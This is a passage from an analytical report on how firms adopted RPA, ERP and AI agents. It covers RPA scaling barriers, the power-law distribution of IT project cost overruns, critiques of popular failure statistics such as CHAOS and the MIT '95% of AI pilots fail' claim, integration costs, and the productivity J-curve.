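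If every organization at scale in 2021–22 had already started in 2017, at most 15% of the 2017 starters (8 out of 53) had reached scale about four years later. Using the 2020 figure of 13% raises the proportion to 25%. Measured against only the 23% of the 2017 sample that had gone as far as a pilot with six robots, the proportions are 35% for 2021–22 and 57% for 2020. These are rough ceilings, because they compare different samples and some of the companies at scale must have started after 2017. Even so, they suggest that a serious pilot is a much better sign of later use than an announcement that a company has begun.

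### Why so few companies scaled up

Most organizations that implemented RPA reported benefits, so disappointment with the robots does not explain the slow progress. In 2018, 95% of the organizations that had implemented RPA told Deloitte that it had improved productivity, and 81% of those that had implemented or scaled it agreed that it had reduced costs. Companies that had abandoned RPA were presumably not asked, so these figures probably overstate how well it worked. Still, Deloitte had asked in 2017 why companies did not install more robots if the robots paid for themselves in about a year, and the survey results do not answer that question.

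Respondents most often cited process fragmentation, meaning that a single piece of work is split among departments and systems, or done differently from place to place. It was the main barrier for 32% of respondents in 2018 and 36% in 2019, and it remained the most common answer in both later surveys. Lack of IT readiness was the main barrier for 17% in both 2018 and 2019.

Fragmented processes hurt RPA because someone has to script a robot's work keystroke by keystroke. Suppose a manufacturer writes a script for supplier invoices at its German office, where invoices arrive by email and a manager approves them in the accounting system. In Spain suppliers use a web portal, and in Poland managers approve invoices on paper. The company needs three scripts, or one procedure that all three offices will accept. Deloitte found that work that looked standard in written instructions often differed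 greatly between countries and business units. In 2020, only 38% of organizations had mature definitions and standards for their processes.

Exceptions have a similar effect. EY recommended automating the simplest 70% of a process and leaving the rest to people, because automating the remaining 30% can double the time needed. A company that takes this advice gets a working robot sooner but still needs staff for the cases that require judgment.

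Scripts also need repair. An RPA script finds an invoice amount by its label or its position on the screen, so an update that moves or renames the field can stop the script or, worse, make it copy the wrong number. Suppose a script uses five screens, each with a 10% chance of changing in a given year. The chance that none of them changes is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so about 41% of such scripts will need attention each year. A pilot with three scripts will need roughly one repair, which the person who wrote them can do in an afternoon. A company with 50 scripts will have about 20 to fix, and if many of them use the same accounting screen, one change can break them all at once. A pilot gives little warning of this workload, and EY lists failing to plan who will run the robots once they are live as a common mistake.

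Daily use also requires more skill than a demonstration. A day or two of training is enough for a demonstration, but EY estimated that an analyst needs at least two weeks in a classroom and two to three months of supervised work to build robots reliable enough for daily use. This is the knowledge barrier Fichman and Kemerer described, except that with RPA companies faced most of it after they had started. Because starting was easy, many could begin before finding out what regular use required.

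IT departments were often reluctant to help. In 2017 they were the least supportive group in Deloitte's survey, busy with maintaining existing systems, moving to the cloud and preparing for new ERP software. Robots still needed secure logins, computers to run on and someone to fix them when they failed. EY observed that business teams could build a robot before IT had time to prepare a place to run it. By 2021–22, 72% of respondents described their IT department as supportive, but the share at scale was still only about 8%. Support from IT was evidently not enough, though a supportive department may still lack the staff or equipment to help.

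Companies could also struggle to fund the next stage. EY warned that when a robot takes over part of a clerk's work, the clerk tends to take up other tasks, perhaps useful ones, so the promised saving never appears in the accounts and management refuses to pay for more robots. Many companies could not have shown a saving anyway. In 2020, half of those running pilots and 36% of those further along had not estimated how long their automation would take to pay for itself.

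Projects also ran late. Only 32 people answered Deloitte's 2017 question about speed. About 20 of them (63%) said that implementation had taken longer than expected, and 37% said that it had cost more. Organizations with pilots expected to recover their costs in 9.3 months on average, while those that had implemented and scaled RPA had needed 11.5 months, about 24% longer. The 11.5-month average excludes projects that were never scaled.

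EY's most quoted figure about those missing projects is that it had seen "as many as 30 to 50%" of first RPA projects fail. This is best read as a practitioner's impression. EY sold help with RPA and was often called in after a first attempt had gone wrong, so it would have seen more than its share of failures. It does not say how many projects the figure covers, or whether a project that finished late, saved less than planned or stopped after the pilot counted as a failure. EY's own example shows why the definition matters. Three common mistakes together turn a job of two to four weeks into one of 10 to 15 weeks. Some managers would cancel such a project, and others would record it as late.

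## How often did large IT projects fail or overrun?

A project's cost overrun can be calculated from its budget and final cost, but whether a late or scaled-back project failed depends on the definition of failure. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) made what they describe as the largest comparison of IT project budgets with final costs. It covers 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 and cost $56.5 billion in total. About half belonged to US federal agencies, which released the records under freedom-of-information law, and the rest came from companies.

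The records included both a budget and a final cost for 4,677 of the projects. The median project cost about as much as planned, but the average project cost 1.8 times its budget because a few cost many times more than planned. The worst was a job to customize a workflow, which had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

*Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1,870 of the 4,677 projects (40%) went over budget and 495 (10.6%) cost more than double their budget. The 2022 article puts 26.5% of "the observations" in this second, extreme group, but that figure is a share of the over-budget projects only.

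The true record is probably worse. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached shared their data, and firms that keep good records may also run projects better. The dataset also leaves out canceled projects. However, private projects cost 1.4 times their budgets on average, compared with 2.1 times for public ones. ERP projects did better than other types, costing 1.3 times their budgets on average, with a median of 0.9. But half of the ERP projects had budgets of about $500,000 or less, so many were probably upgrades or additions rather than new company-wide systems.

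### Why the average is a poor guide

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the extreme overruns follow a power law. Let x be a project's final cost divided by its budget. Among projects that cost more than x0 times their budgets,

P(cost above x) = (x0 / x)^a

Here x0 is 2, where the pattern begins, and a determines how quickly larger overruns become rare. The best estimate of a is 1.3. (The article gives 2.3 because it writes the same curve in a form whose exponent is always one higher.) Of the projects that cost more than twice their budgets, the formula implies that 41% cost over four times their budgets, 12% over ten times and 5% over twenty times. These are 4.3%, 1.3% and 0.5% of all projects.

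Projects that cost more than twice their budgets cost 2a / (a − 1) times their budgets on average, as long as a is above 1. The table shows how quickly that average grows as a falls.

| a | Share of these projects costing over 10 times their budgets | Average cost, as a multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 3 |
| 2 | 4% | 4 |
| 1.3 | 12% | 8.7 |
| 1.1 | 17% | 22 |
| 1 | 20% | no limit |

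When a is 1, the number of projects halves each time the ratio of cost to budget doubles. Projects that cost 4 to 8 times their budgets then add as much to the total as those that cost 2 to 4 times, and the same holds for every higher band, without limit. The average therefore tends to keep rising as more projects enter the sample, and never settles. When a is below 1, each higher band adds more than the one before.

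When a is 1.3, each band adds about 81% as much as the one below it, so the average is finite. But the 0.7% of all projects that cost over 16 times their budgets account for more than half of the extreme group's total, measured in multiples of budget. A company with records of 50 past projects has about a 70% chance of never having had such a project. If it uses those records as its reference class, it will probably underestimate the average.

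Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and conclude that IT projects have no finite average overrun. When they fit the curve only to projects above a cutoff between 7.1 and 18.8 times budget, a falls below 1, which makes the average infinite. By their main curve, only about 100 projects lie above even the lowest cutoff in that range, so the estimate is uncertain. Real overruns are also limited, because a company would eventually cancel the project or go bankrupt. The infinite average is best read as a warning that an average from past projects is unstable.

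Setting aside enough for the average overrun does little to protect a single project from a large one, even if the average is correct. If a company budgets $1 million for a project and sets aside $1.8 million, because projects cost 1.8 times their budgets on average, it will usually have money left over. But the project has a 10.6% chance of costing more than $2 million, in which case the average cost is $8.7 million. If the company runs 20 such projects and their overruns are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one will cost more than double its budget.

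Power laws are also easy to misuse. *Double Whammy* (2013), an early working paper by Budzier and Flyvbjerg on the same subject, suggests that a project 20% over budget at the halfway point should expect a final overrun of 20 to the power of 2.1, or 540%. Writing the same overrun as 0.2 gives 3%. A sound forecast can't depend on how the percentage is written, so planners should ignore this rule.

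### Two earlier samples

The average also varies widely between samples. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, studied 1,471 projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%, compared with 80% in the later study. One in six projects overran by 200% on average, so the other five-sixths must have averaged about 8% under budget. The projects in the 2011 sample were much bigger, costing $167 million on average, against $14.7 million in the later sample.

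*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) analyzed 1,355 public-sector projects. The typical project had no cost overrun and took 24% longer than planned. But 18% went more than 25% over budget, and the median overrun in that group was 130%. Most risk models assume a bell-shaped distribution, under which fewer than 1% of projects would have finished more than 30% under budget or more than 25% over.

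This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the two samples probably consist largely of the same projects. Public agencies ran 92% (about 1,353) of the 1,471 projects in the 2011 study. Budzier and Flyvbjerg also report that half of public projects had recently lost an average of 75% of their budgets. A project that spends a quarter of its original budget and delivers a quarter of the system looks like a saving in the cost data, so a typical overrun of zero does not mean that the typical project delivered what its sponsors wanted.

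Buying a finished product did not remove the risk. In the public-sector sample, about a quarter of standard software projects went more than 25% over budget, against 18% of those that built custom software. (The paper gives both 24% and 26% for standard software.)

### How one fault becomes an extreme overrun

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns arise because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. To test the idea, they simulated a project with 300 components, each expected to cost one unit. About half had no other components depending on them and most of the rest had a few, but one had 75 and another had 25. In each run, the program picked a component at random and gave it an overrun of up to 280 units. The same overrun then spread to every component that depended on the first one, then to the components that depended on those, and so on.

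A fault's effect on the project's cost depends heavily on which component it starts in. An overrun of 30 units in an isolated component raises the cost from 300 to 330, or 10% over budget. If the same overrun starts in the component with 75 dependents and spreads to them, 76 components each cost 30 units more. The total is then 2,580, or 8.6 times the budget, before the fault spreads any further.

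In 5,000 runs, the simulated overruns followed a power law with an exponent a of about 1.5, similar to the 1.3 for real projects. The simulated curve starts at about 29 times the budget, but the real one starts at twice the budget. The researchers assumed that a fault spreads at full strength and that nobody tries to contain it. The simulation shows that dependence could produce extreme overruns, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism on actual projects.

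An ERP project at Levi Strauss, the clothing company, shows how such a chain can develop. By 2003 the company operated in more than 110 countries, and its national computer systems did not work together. According to Flyvbjerg and Budzier, managers decided to replace them with a single system from the German software company SAP and hired Deloitte to lead the work. The proposed budget was less than $5 million.

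Then Walmart, a major customer, required the new system to connect to its own supply-chain software. Weak procedures for financial reporting almost forced Levi Strauss to restate its published results. During the changeover, the company could not fill orders and closed its three US distribution centers for a week. In the second quarter of 2008, it took a $192.5 million charge against earnings, and its chief information officer had to resign.

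The charge at Levi Strauss was at least 38 times the original budget, but it isn't directly comparable with the overruns above. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compare the cost of building a system with its estimate, while the charge was meant to cover all the damage from the botched project. A company could build an ERP system on budget, and so count as a success in the cost data, but still lose a lot of money because it cannot ship its products.

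A large changeover can finish close to its budget and schedule. While Emirates Bank was replacing its core banking system, it merged with another bank, which doubled the size of the project. It then switched branches, cash machines, online banking and call centers to the new system at the same time. The project finished 18% over its original budget and 7% late. Flyvbjerg and Budzier credit several decisions, including dividing the work into separate modules and refusing changes to the project's scope, but one success isn't enough to tell which of them mattered.

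### Popular failure rates

The most quoted failure rates for IT projects come from Standish Group's *CHAOS* (1995). The firm surveyed 365 IT executives and reported that 16.2% of projects succeeded, meaning they finished on time and on budget with every planned feature. Another 52.7% were "challenged", meaning they finished late, over budget and missing features. Companies canceled the remaining 31.1%.

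The Standish Group's sample may have been skewed from the start. *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* cites a later Standish publication that described asking the executives for "failure stories". When Jørgensen and Moløkken, who wrote the paper, asked the firm how it had selected projects, it replied that explaining this would be like giving its business away.

Jørgensen and Moløkken also could not establish what the survey's best-known cost figure meant. The 1995 report states in one place that challenged projects cost 189% of their estimates, an overrun of 89%, but elsewhere implies an overrun of 189%. Standish Group's own breakdown of the answers gives an overrun of about 89%. Moløkken and Jørgensen's *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* found much lower overruns of 30% to 40% in other surveys, in which 60% to 80% of projects took more work or more time than planned.

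In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010), Eveleens and Verhoef object to the Chaos reports' definition of success, which measures only how well a project matched its estimates and penalizes only estimates that were too low. Suppose one manager estimates $1 million and spends $1.05 million, while another estimates $3 million for the same system and spends $2 million. Only the second project counts as a success, so managers who are rewarded for success defined this way will learn to inflate their estimates. When Eveleens and Verhoef applied the definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects, the results did not reflect how the projects had gone.

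Many projects in the early 1990s did miss their plans. The 31.1% cancellation rate is much less certain, because nobody outside the firm knows how many failure stories went into it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out canceled projects, so they can't provide a better figure. Forecasters therefore have a fair base rate for overruns but not for cancellations.

The common claim that half or more of CRM projects fail also needs a stated sample and a definition of failure. Suppose a company installs CRM software on time and on budget, but only 40 of its 100 salespeople keep their records up to date. The project succeeded if the goal was to stay within budget, failed if the goal was a complete customer database, and may or may not have raised sales. Flyvbjerg and Budzier included CRM systems in their 2011 sample but did not report them separately, and the 2022 study has no CRM category. Until better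 figures are available, the overrun rates for IT projects in general are a safer guide to the cost of CRM projects, but they don't measure whether salespeople use the software.

### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

More recently, MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) stated that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. NANDA is a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops ways for AI agents to work together. According to PPC Land's *MIT reveals 95% of GenAI initiatives fail*, NANDA's researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed projects. The figure became famous in August 2025, when Estrada's Fortune article *MIT report* (2025) presented it as the share of company pilots that were failing.

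MIT NANDA found that 60% of organizations had evaluated AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had tried one in a pilot and 5% had put one into production. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, points out that 80% of the organizations never ran a pilot, so they could not have had one fail. Of the 20% that did run one, a quarter succeeded.

The definition of success was also strict, requiring users or executives to say that the tool had caused a "marked and sustained" improvement in productivity or profit. A tool that saved a little time or only paid for itself did not count. The 95% figure also leaves out general-purpose chatbots, which did much better, with about 83% of pilots leading to implementation.

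Even the success rate of a quarter is very uncertain. Wiblin infers that the 5% figure comes from the 52 interviews, which would make it two or three organizations. If 3 out of 52 succeeded, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%. If about ten organizations ran pilots and three succeeded, the interval for pilots runs from about 7% to 65%. Both calculations assume a random sample, but this sample wasn't random. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objects that the report doesn't provide the data readers would need to reconstruct the 95% failure figure.

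A survey that asked a different question gave nearly the opposite result. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) contrasts the 95% with a Wharton business school report, published two months later, in which 75% of companies were already seeing a positive return. Wharton (2025) surveyed about 800 people in the United States with a 15-minute online questionnaire. Respondents may have been judging projects they had approved themselves. Both figures could still be accurate, because a small positive return is much easier to achieve than a marked and sustained improvement.

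MIT NANDA's researchers also had an interest in the outcome. Their report attributes the failures to tools that do not learn or remember, recommends agents as the remedy, and lists NANDA among the frameworks that support them. Wiblin notes that all four people behind the report work on agent technology. Most of the tools studied were not agents, and they ran on models now well out of date, so the 95% figure is not a base rate for agents. It is a small, rough sign that many companies looked at custom AI tools without going on to use them.

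### Separate agents and shared systems

An agent that pays one department's invoices is a much smaller project than a new ERP system for a whole company, but small projects can also overrun badly, as the $1,500 job that cost $425,000 shows. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference in extreme overruns between small and large projects, or between short and long ones. Budzier and Flyvbjerg had earlier found that each extra year added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk, but the later study used a larger and more varied sample.

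Dividing one project into 20 smaller ones also cuts the risk of spending more than ten times the total budget by only about half, if the projects are independent and all follow the same power law. A single $2 million project has a 1.3% chance of costing more than $20 million. If a company replaces it with 20 projects of $100,000 each and 19 stay on budget, the other has to cost more than 181 times its budget for the total to exceed $20 million. The chance that one of the 20 does so is about 0.6%.

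The greater benefit is that the company can stop one project without disrupting the others. If it cancels any of the 20 projects whose cost reaches $300,000 and returns the work to clerks, each failure adds at most $200,000 to the bill, or 10% of the original $2 million. Levi Strauss could not simply stop, because its orders already depended on the new system. Managers must also be willing to stop, and Kahneman's curriculum team carried on even after hearing how badly similar projects had gone.

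Agents are separate in this sense only if they do not rely on the same things. If all 20 use one supplier list, one permissions system and one AI model, a mistake in the list or a faulty model update could affect all of them on the same day, much as a fault spreads from the component with 75 dependents. The company would also need enough clerks who still know how to do the work.

Agents that share little should therefore produce fewer extreme overruns than a single system on which everything depends, but this is an inference from the simulation and a few cases. Agents may not escape the old pattern just because they are new, since Budzier and Flyvbjerg report that projects whose own staff described them as unique were three times as likely to end in an extreme overrun. The overrun data cover only the cost of building a system, not losses once it is running, such as those from an agent paying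 the wrong supplier.

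## Where did the cost and delay of integration come from?

Integration cost is everything a company spends to make a new system work, beyond the price of the system itself. In an ERP rollout, much of that cost came from deciding how the company would do its work, which no software supplier could decide for it.

### The parts of an ERP rollout

A manufacturer that replaces its separate purchasing, warehouse and accounting programs with one ERP system first has to clean its data. Purchasing may list a supplier as "Smith Ltd" and the warehouse as "Smith Limited", while accounting may have two bank accounts on file for it, one of them closed. Software can suggest which records match, but somebody who knows the supplier has to settle the doubtful cases. If 2,000 of the company's 20,000 supplier records are doubtful and each takes ten minutes, one person will need about two months to settle them,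 and the product and customer records still have to be checked.

The company then has to connect the new system to the programs it keeps, such as payroll and the bank's payment service. Each connection has to convert records between formats and handle problems, such as a payment that the bank rejects after the ERP system has marked it as paid.

Redesigning processes is harder to schedule because people have to agree. Plant managers may be used to ordering urgent parts by phone and sending the paperwork later. If the ERP system won't accept a delivery without a purchase order, either the managers change their habits or the company pays to change the software. The company must also decide who may add a supplier, change bank details, approve an order or release a payment. Auditors usually want different people to add suppliers and release payments, because anyone who could do both could pay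 a fictitious company.

Training takes staff away from their normal work. Three days of training for 1,000 employees takes 3,000 working days, or more than 13 person-years. A cautious company also runs the old and new systems together for a while to compare the results, so staff enter the same transactions twice. A company that skips this step avoids the double work but has no system to fall back on if the new one fails.

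Companies that did too little of this work could perform worse after launch. Nicolaou and Bhattacharya (2006) list the suspected causes of the temporary fall in performance that often followed an ERP launch, including poor training and testing, users who did not understand the system, and operations more complex than the planners had assumed. Better software alone would have fixed few of these problems.

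A reliable split between ERP license fees and other costs is hard to find. The nearest figure covers technology in general. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) reports that for every $1 companies invest in tangible technology, they spend up to $10 on intangibles such as redesigning processes and retraining staff. At that upper limit, technology would make up about 9% of the total. Because the ratio is a maximum and comes from research that estimates intangible investment from stock-market values, it is not a sound basis for calculating an ERP budget from the license fee.

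### What companies had to build around computers

In the 1990s the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied why some companies gained much more from computers than others. According to AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, a summary of their work, the long-term benefits of computers were two to eight times the short-term ones. They attributed this to companies also having to reorganize, which takes years. Companies that combined computers with decentralized work practices, in which lower-level staff make more of the decisions, were about 5% more productive than companies that had neither. Companies that bought computers without changing how people worked could end up worse off than if they had bought none.

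Well-run companies may be good at both buying computers and organizing work, so the combination may not account for all of the 5%. A 2002 study by Andrew McAfee comes closer to an experiment. At one US high-tech manufacturer, all the departments that handled customer orders switched to a new ERP system at the same time. Immediately afterward, orders took longer and fewer arrived on time, but after several months both measures were significantly better than before the switch. The company had hardly redesigned its processes, so learning the new system was apparently enough to slow it down, though we can't tell from one company how long such a dip usually lasts.

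If the benefits depend on this later work, they should appear when a company starts using a system rather than when it buys it. Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu tested this in *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?* (2006). They used a large software vendor's sales records, which gave separate dates for purchase and first use at 623 large US companies between 1998 and 2005. Buying ERP had no measurable relationship with performance. Companies that had started using it had about 7% higher sales per employee and turned over their stock about 16% faster, though they were no more profitable.

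These results count against the idea that prosperous companies simply buy more software. But capable companies could still be more likely to finish an installation, which some buyers never did. The 7% also disappeared when Aral and colleagues controlled for CRM and supply-chain software, perhaps because companies that succeeded with ERP went on to buy those too. The 7% is therefore a poor guide to what an average buyer should expect.

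Scientific-Atlanta, a network equipment maker and one of the companies interviewed, decided to buy an ERP system in 1992, bought it in December 1994 and began installing it in July 1995. The first phase went live in April 1996 and the full system in January 1997, 25 months after the purchase. Seven of those months passed before installation began. A survey that counted purchases would have recorded adoption about two years before the full system was in use.

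### The productivity J-curve

This kind of work also distorts measures of productivity. Suppose a company has 100 employees who make 1,000 units a year, or 10 each. It buys a new system and moves ten employees to cleaning data, redesigning processes and training colleagues. Output falls to 900 units, so measured productivity falls to 9 units per employee. But the ten have also produced a better way of working, which the accounts do not record as output. If it is worth 100 units, true productivity is still 10 units per employee.

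Two years later the ten are back at their old jobs, and the improved processes let the company make 1,150 units. Measured productivity is now 11.5. Part of that gain is a return on the earlier investment, but the accounts never recorded the investment, so the whole gain looks like a sudden rise in efficiency. Measured productivity has dipped and then risen above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

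*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models this effect for general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and computers, which have many uses, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Measured productivity growth is too low while unrecorded investment is growing quickly and too high once companies collect the returns. If investment settles at a steady rate, the two errors cancel out. With the correction for computer hardware and software, the paper estimates that US productivity was 15.9% higher than the official measure by the end of 2017.

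Researchers use share prices to estimate investments that accountants haven't recorded. If a company buys $1 million of computers and its stock-market value rises by $3 million, they attribute the extra $2 million to the training and new processes that came with the computers, and to the cost of installing them quickly. But investors may also have been paying for market power or hopes of future growth. And the share price reflects what a new process is worth, which may be much more than it cost to create.

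In this model the dip is largely a measurement error. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* that AI can also cause real disruption. With the US Census Bureau, they surveyed factories about their use of AI in 2021 and combined the answers with production records. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms between 2012 and 2017. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with a 1.33% fall in productivity at first. Factories that used AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers, which suggests that production itself was changing.

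A second method, designed to separate causation from correlation, estimated a loss of about 44%. That figure applies only to businesses on the margin of adopting AI, and McElheran and colleagues warn against treating it as typical. Older factories lost the most. About half of their loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had previously worked well, such as regular reviews of production targets and problems.

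On average, early adopters that survived went on to grow faster. Among younger factories, the same step up in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021. But the surveys do not record when each factory adopted AI, and the performance data end in 2022, so we can't tell how long factories took to break even. The factories also used an earlier kind of AI, for tasks such as spotting defects and predicting machine failures. An agent that handles invoices does not interrupt a production line, so the dip it causes may well be smaller.

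Brynjolfsson wrote or co-wrote nearly all this research, including the 2026 playbook, and he cofounded a company that measures the benefits of AI. The studies use different data but start from the same theory, so they are not fully independent confirmations of it.

### Linked tasks at AT&T

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied a much older case, the automation of telephone switching. In early telephone networks, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Small telephone companies began using a mechanical switch soon after its invention in 1889, but AT&T, which dominated the US market, installed its first dial telephones only in 1919. Dial service covered 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the company replaced its last local operators in 1978. The figures for 1930 and 1940 give a growth rate k of about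 0.12, close to that of ERP, although they describe one company's network rather than a population of firms.

Connecting calls was a narrow task, but much of AT&T's business was built around the operators who did it. They also timed calls, wrote the tickets used for billing and helped callers who had the wrong number. Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, so AT&T had to add letters to the dial, which had only numbers. It also had to issue new telephones and directories, rewire its exchanges, teach the public to dial and get regulators to approve new prices.

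Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such links can make a good machine unprofitable. Each activity, such as billing, involves a task of its own and one task that all activities share, here connecting the call. The cost of an activity is

cost = 1 − (α / 2) × (number of its two tasks automated) − β (if both tasks use the same method)

Here α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the saving from doing both the same way, whether by hand or by machine. The table uses illustrative values of 0.2 for α and 0.15 for β.

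| What the company automates | Formula | Cost of each activity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − β | 0.85 |
| Only connecting calls | 1 − α / 2 | 0.90 |
| Both tasks | 1 − α − β | 0.65 |

The machine connects calls more cheaply than an operator, but installing it without changing anything else raises the total cost, because the mismatch costs more (0.15) than the machine saves (0.10). The total cost rises whenever β is greater than α / 2. Automating everything would cut the cost by 24%, but a company with ten activities would then have to pay for eleven changes instead of one.

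Linked tasks explain only part of the 89 years. AT&T's own tests in the early 1900s failed, and machines took about another decade to match operators for speed and accuracy. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the slow spread after 1919 mainly to cost. Switches paid for themselves in large cities, where the number of possible connections had become unmanageable, but not in small towns until the technology improved or the towns grew. AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, though Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation gave it reasons to invest in equipment.

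Automation also did not remove all the work. In 1917 AT&T's engineers expected mechanical switching to reduce the need for operators by 70% to 80%. In cities of up to 100,000 people, it cut their number by nearly half, though the comparison is rough because the engineers had larger cities in mind. People still had to handle long-distance, information and emergency calls, and the number of clerks and mechanics rose.

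An agent that reads invoices and proposes payments has few links of this kind, because a clerk still approves each payment and the later steps stay the same. Letting the agent release money affects many more people. Auditors need a new way to check payments, suppliers need somebody who can explain a refusal, and the finance department has to manage cash without a clerk who can delay payments. The last stage of adoption may therefore need more integration work than all the earlier ones, even if the agent does not change.

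### Which costs do agents share?

The best recent evidence on integrating AI comes from Pereira and colleagues, who studied 51 deployments at 41 organizations in seven countries. They held at least one structured hour-long interview for each company and asked for internal documents to support the answers. Every project had to be past the pilot stage, in use for at least three months and producing measurable value, so the sample shows what successful projects had to do but can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Only about ten of the deployments involved agents that completed tasks without human intervention.

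Most of the practitioners (77%) said change management, data quality or process redesign had been harder to fix than any technical problem. In 61% of cases, the organization had already failed at an earlier AI project, and the accounts of the later success did not include the cost of that failure. A company that copies the successful project's budget will therefore probably set aside too little. The share of companies with a failed attempt must be higher among all those that tried AI, because the sample leaves out those that failed and gave up.

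Integration times varied widely. One technology company redesigned its customer support around AI and launched it in six months, while a large bank said that similar projects took it several years. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the organization matters more than the technology. That is plausible, but the bank also faced stricter rules and had a history of trouble with regulators, so the two companies' projects were not really comparable.

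A narrow project at a logistics company in the study went quickly but required work from the company's own people, little of which would show up in a supplier's bill. The company received more than 100,000 repair invoices a year by email, fax and phone, and seven employees matched them to templates and typed them into its ERP system. An AI system took over most of this work after eight weeks, and the staff fell to two. The company first had to sort through about 750 templates, most of them duplicates that nobody had ever reviewed. Its experts also checked thousands of the system's results on top of their normal jobs, and its president reviewed progress every week.

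The system was 85% accurate. If that means 15 in every 100 invoices contained a mistake, the company has about 15,000 faulty invoices a year, or 60 each working day. Two people could correct that many if the system flagged them, but finding unflagged mistakes would mean checking every invoice. The president was satisfied because he wanted to clear a backlog. The same accuracy would be disastrous in a system that released payments.

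The cost of cleaning data has probably fallen more than any of the other older costs. Only 6% of the deployments started with fully ready data, but in 88% the AI could use material that earlier software could not, such as scanned forms and recorded calls. The data also did not have to be in one place, as long as the AI could access it. Here too the sample makes the technology look better than it is, because it leaves out projects that failed because of bad data. A model that can read two conflicting supplier records still cannot determine which bank account is correct unless somebody has recorded it.

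Connections and permissions remain expensive, partly because many companies never finished the work ERP was supposed to do. In Forrester's *Agentic ERP Won't Scale Until CIOs Control The Proof, The Price*, only 7% of the people responsible for ERP at large companies said they ran a single installed copy of the system. The rest have several, often because they bought other companies or let regions choose their own settings. One copy may count a 30-day payment term from the invoice date and another from delivery. An agent that works correctly in the first would pay at the wrong time in the second, so the company has to check the agent's rules, connections and permissions for each copy.

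Forrester also found that 65% of ERP users considered data accuracy complex and 64% said the same of security and compliance. Forrester sells advice on these problems, but its figures fit with Bain's *How Soon Will Agentic AI Redefine Enterprise Resource Planning?* (2025), which surveyed nearly 500 IT leaders. Of those leaders, 35% said their ERP system helped them adopt AI and 27% said it got in the way. The more technically advanced companies were more likely to find it helpful. Earlier integration work can evidently make the next system cheaper to install.

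Security requirements also delayed integration. The bank in the Stanford study banned software outside its own network, which ruled out most modern AI. It spent years building a system that removes customers' names, account numbers and sums from each message, sends the rest to an outside model, and puts the details back into the reply. Later projects could reuse this system, so a forecast based on the bank's first project would overestimate how long later ones take.

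### Testing, monitoring and usage fees

Agents also bring testing costs that were small or absent with earlier systems. ERP software and RPA scripts follow fixed rules, so a tester who has checked a rule can expect the same result next time. An agent may treat two similar invoices differently, so a company has to estimate its error rate. If an agent handles 500 test invoices without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, because an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing the test. On 100,000 invoices a year, that is 600 mistakes. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 test invoices without an error, and they must resemble the invoices that will arrive later. It should also repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

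Monitoring continues for as long as the agent runs. Forrester advises companies to keep evidence of who approved each action, which identity carried it out, what data it used and who is responsible for the result. An ERP system already records which employee released a payment, but it may not record what an agent read before deciding to release one. Companies must also protect the agent's access rights. Forrester cites a flaw in ServiceNow, a widely used business platform, that could have let attackers impersonate users with special privileges. Having staff review the agent's decisions is a further cost.

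Usage fees make the running cost harder to predict. Companies traditionally paid for ERP software by the license or the user, but vendors increasingly charge for agents by the amount of work they do. Suppose each step costs $0.10, a simple invoice takes four steps and a disputed one takes 20. If 5% of 100,000 invoices a year are disputed, the bill is $48,000. If the share rises to 15%, the bill rises by a third, to $64,000. In Forrester's survey, 30% of respondents who buy software by subscription already considered unpredictable usage charges a problem. Uber used up its AI budget within months after its engineers adopted Claude Code, a coding agent.

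## How accurate were past forecasts of business technology?

Uber's AI budget ran out because its engineers used more AI than the company had expected. Technology forecasts have a reputation for the opposite mistake, predicting too much too soon. Both mistakes occur, so anyone correcting a new forecast needs some idea of which one it is likely to contain.

### Why forecasts miss

Some forecasters are too optimistic without meaning to be. Kahneman's curriculum team, for example, gained nothing by underestimating how long its textbook would take. Such optimism appears even in private estimates that nobody will act on. It should fade when people quickly learn how their earlier forecasts turned out.

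Other forecasters understate costs on purpose, which Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo call deception, as opposed to delusion. Managers competing for a limited budget may fear that if they estimate honestly, they will lose to a colleague who doesn't. If this is common, managers' private estimates will be higher than the ones they submit, and many submitted estimates will fall just below the sum that needs the board's approval. The errors will also persist however experienced the planners are, as Flyvbjerg has argued they do in public works. Persistent errors are weak evidence of deception, though, because a manager who plans one ERP system in a decade has little chance to learn from honest mistakes.

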